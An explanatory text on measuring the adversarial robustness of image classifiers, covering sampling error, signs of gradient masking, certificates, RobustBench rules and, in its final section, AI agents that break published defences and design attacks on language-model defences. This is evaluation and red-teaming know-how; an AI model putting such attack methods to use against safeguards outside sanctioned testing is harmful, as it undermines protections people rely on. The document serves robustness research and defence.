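### Sampling error and query limits

For a measured accuracy $p$ on $N$ images, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 52% accuracy, this is 3.1 points on 1,000 images, about 10 points on 100 and 1 point on 10,000. The 2-point difference between PGD and RayS in the example could therefore easily be due to chance. However, each of the 80 images is a definite failure of PGD regardless of the sample size.

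Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only for the images tested. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a tutorial in which two attacks leave a network with 52% accuracy on 50 images. On the leaderboard, the same network has 59.53% accuracy under all four attacks in AutoAttack. The stronger test gave the higher figure because the small sample happened to contain a larger share of images that the attacks could break.

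Stopping an attack early can only make a model look more robust. Sampling error can go in either direction, and a larger test set reduces it but does not correct the error from stopping early. If the tester in the example had stopped RayS at 1,000 queries, it would have broken only 200 images, 190 of which PGD had also broken. Measured robust accuracy would have been 59%, and the other 10 images would have been the only evidence that PGD had failed.

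### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues list several results that should be impossible if an attack works properly. The list relies on the same reasoning as the comparison of black-box and white-box attacks, that an attacker with more options should do at least as well as one with fewer.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack on any image. A few exceptions are normal because no attack is perfect, so testers have to choose a threshold for the gap in accuracy. The 0.2 points used in AutoAttack is strict. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework that automates robustness tests, uses 0.15, presumably 15 percentage points. This seems too lenient because it would have missed the problem with Feature Scattering, which had 54.8% accuracy under PGD with the margin loss and 44.5% under RayS.

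Accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation budget ε grows, because the attacker can eventually replace the whole image. If it stays well above zero, the attack isn't working. A tester should therefore plot accuracy against ε and extend the curve until it reaches zero, even when the threat model covers only small changes. Accuracy should also never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

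An iterative attack such as PGD should beat a one-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method, because it can begin with the same kind of step and then improve on it. Mahmood and colleagues found a case that shows two warning signs. At ε = 255/255, every iterative attack with cross-entropy left their ballot classifiers with some accuracy, but the one-step attack reduced the accuracy of one classifier to zero. This is probably because the single step crossed the whole range of pixel values, while the iterative attacks moved a short distance into a region where the gradient was zero and stopped.

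A tester can also check a defence by random guessing, trying 10,000 or more random changes of the permitted size on each image. These changes should almost never succeed where PGD fails.

A warning sign indicates a problem with the attack, so the measured accuracy is too high by an unknown amount. It does not by itself show that the model is weak. An evaluation without warning signs can also be unsound. For example, the SPSA test did not reveal the problem in Adversarial Interpolation because it used the same misleading loss as PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because some useless defences would probably pass every item. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes treating gradient masking as a matter of degree, which fits results like the 80 images better than a yes-or-no verdict.

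### When a passed black-box test says little

Query attacks do badly against randomised models, so high accuracy under Square Attack may be due only to noise in the attack's comparisons. But randomness does not always protect a model. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) examined ensembles that choose a network at random for each query. When the networks shared an architecture and had only standard training, ordinary PGD still worked very well because the same adversarial examples fooled all of them. Ensembles of more diverse networks resisted PGD unless the attack averaged over the random choices.

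A small query budget can make any model look robust, as it did with the undefended CLIP model. Transfer tests provide little evidence about robustness if the surrogate differs from the target in the part that matters, as it did for the 2017 denoiser.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, shows how convincing such results can be. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. It withstood several leading attacks. Changes designed to make the network predict a particular class also looked like that class to a person, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

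*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, at ε = 8/255.

An early version of the attack used in the re-test had a bug that let it exceed the perturbation budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit, and finds that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack stays within bounds. The 11% and 14% are the corrected figures, and they still show that the original evaluation greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

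The tester can easily prevent this kind of mistake by saving every adversarial image, measuring its largest change from the original and classifying it again with separate code. AutoAttack prints the largest change at the end of each run for this purpose.

### Proofs of robustness

A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget for a particular image. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks do not.

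For a linear model, the proof is simple. In the earlier two-pixel example, the score was $0.9 + \delta_1 - 2\delta_2$. If neither value can change by more than 0.2, the lowest possible score is $0.9 - 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.3$. This is still positive, so the label cannot change.

A common method for networks calculates the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide because the method treats each unit's range separately. Suppose two units both equal δ, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the score is 0.3 plus the first unit minus the second. The units cancel out, so the score is always 0.3. But the method has to allow for the first unit being −0.2 while the second is 0.2, which gives a lower bound of −0.1. The proof fails even though the model is robust. Over many layers, such errors grow until the bound is useless, unless the developer trained the network to keep the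 ranges narrow.

One network on RobustBench trained this way has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%. The true value for the test images must lie between the two, so no future attack can lower the result by more than 0.4 points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The best adversarially trained network has more than twice the measured robust accuracy, but there is no proof that a stronger attack won't lower it.

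Randomised smoothing works on larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has probability $p$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the distance is 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers L∞ changes of up to about 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the usual budget. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* likewise notes that the certified distances are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

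A certificate also applies only to the images it was calculated for. Certificates for a large test set give a good estimate of how often a proof will succeed on new images, but they guarantee nothing about any particular one.

### RobustBench's rules and scores

RobustBench accepts only defences with generally non-zero gradients, deterministic outputs and no optimisation loop when classifying an image. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and invite others to submit adaptive attacks. They also accept models with certificates.

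The leaderboard's rules make its scores more reliable but exclude many defences, including JPEG compression, input noise and most diffusion purifiers. A purifier's accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore not be compared with the leaderboard scores.

In spring 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, from a large network adversarially trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy without an attack was 93.68%. The original adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%.

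For most of the leading models, AutoAttack's result is the lowest on record or within a tenth of a point of it. AutoAttack may be close to the best possible attack on these networks, or few people may have tried hard to beat it on each one.

### Can AI agents break defences?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each one needed careful tuning to the defence. AI agents have since begun to do part of this work.

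Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* from 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from an online course. An agent receives the source code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half of its clean accuracy. To find working defences, the team selected 211 papers with public code, but could run the code from only 46.

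They split the task into four steps and recorded how far each agent got. The best agent in the first version used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Step completed | Published defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in the required form | 31 |
| Get gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

In 29 of the 40 failures, the agent never obtained a usable gradient. Old software caused much of the trouble, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. These failures provide little evidence about whether the defences are robust.

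In the final version, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while a combination of agents broke 37% and 87% respectively. The simplified versions are based on real defences, so the gap suggests that untidy code hindered the agents more than the ideas behind the defences did.

A score of 100% may not be possible. The original adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken even if an agent matched the best standard test. The scores are also out of date, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025.

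Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants could read the code of three recent defences and design attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to those methods, so they were mainly improving and combining known ideas, which is often what adaptive attacks on image defences require.

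Attacks by AI agents are now cheap enough to include in any evaluation. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, they cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The tester can confirm a successful attack by classifying the altered images, but should read the agent's log before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.
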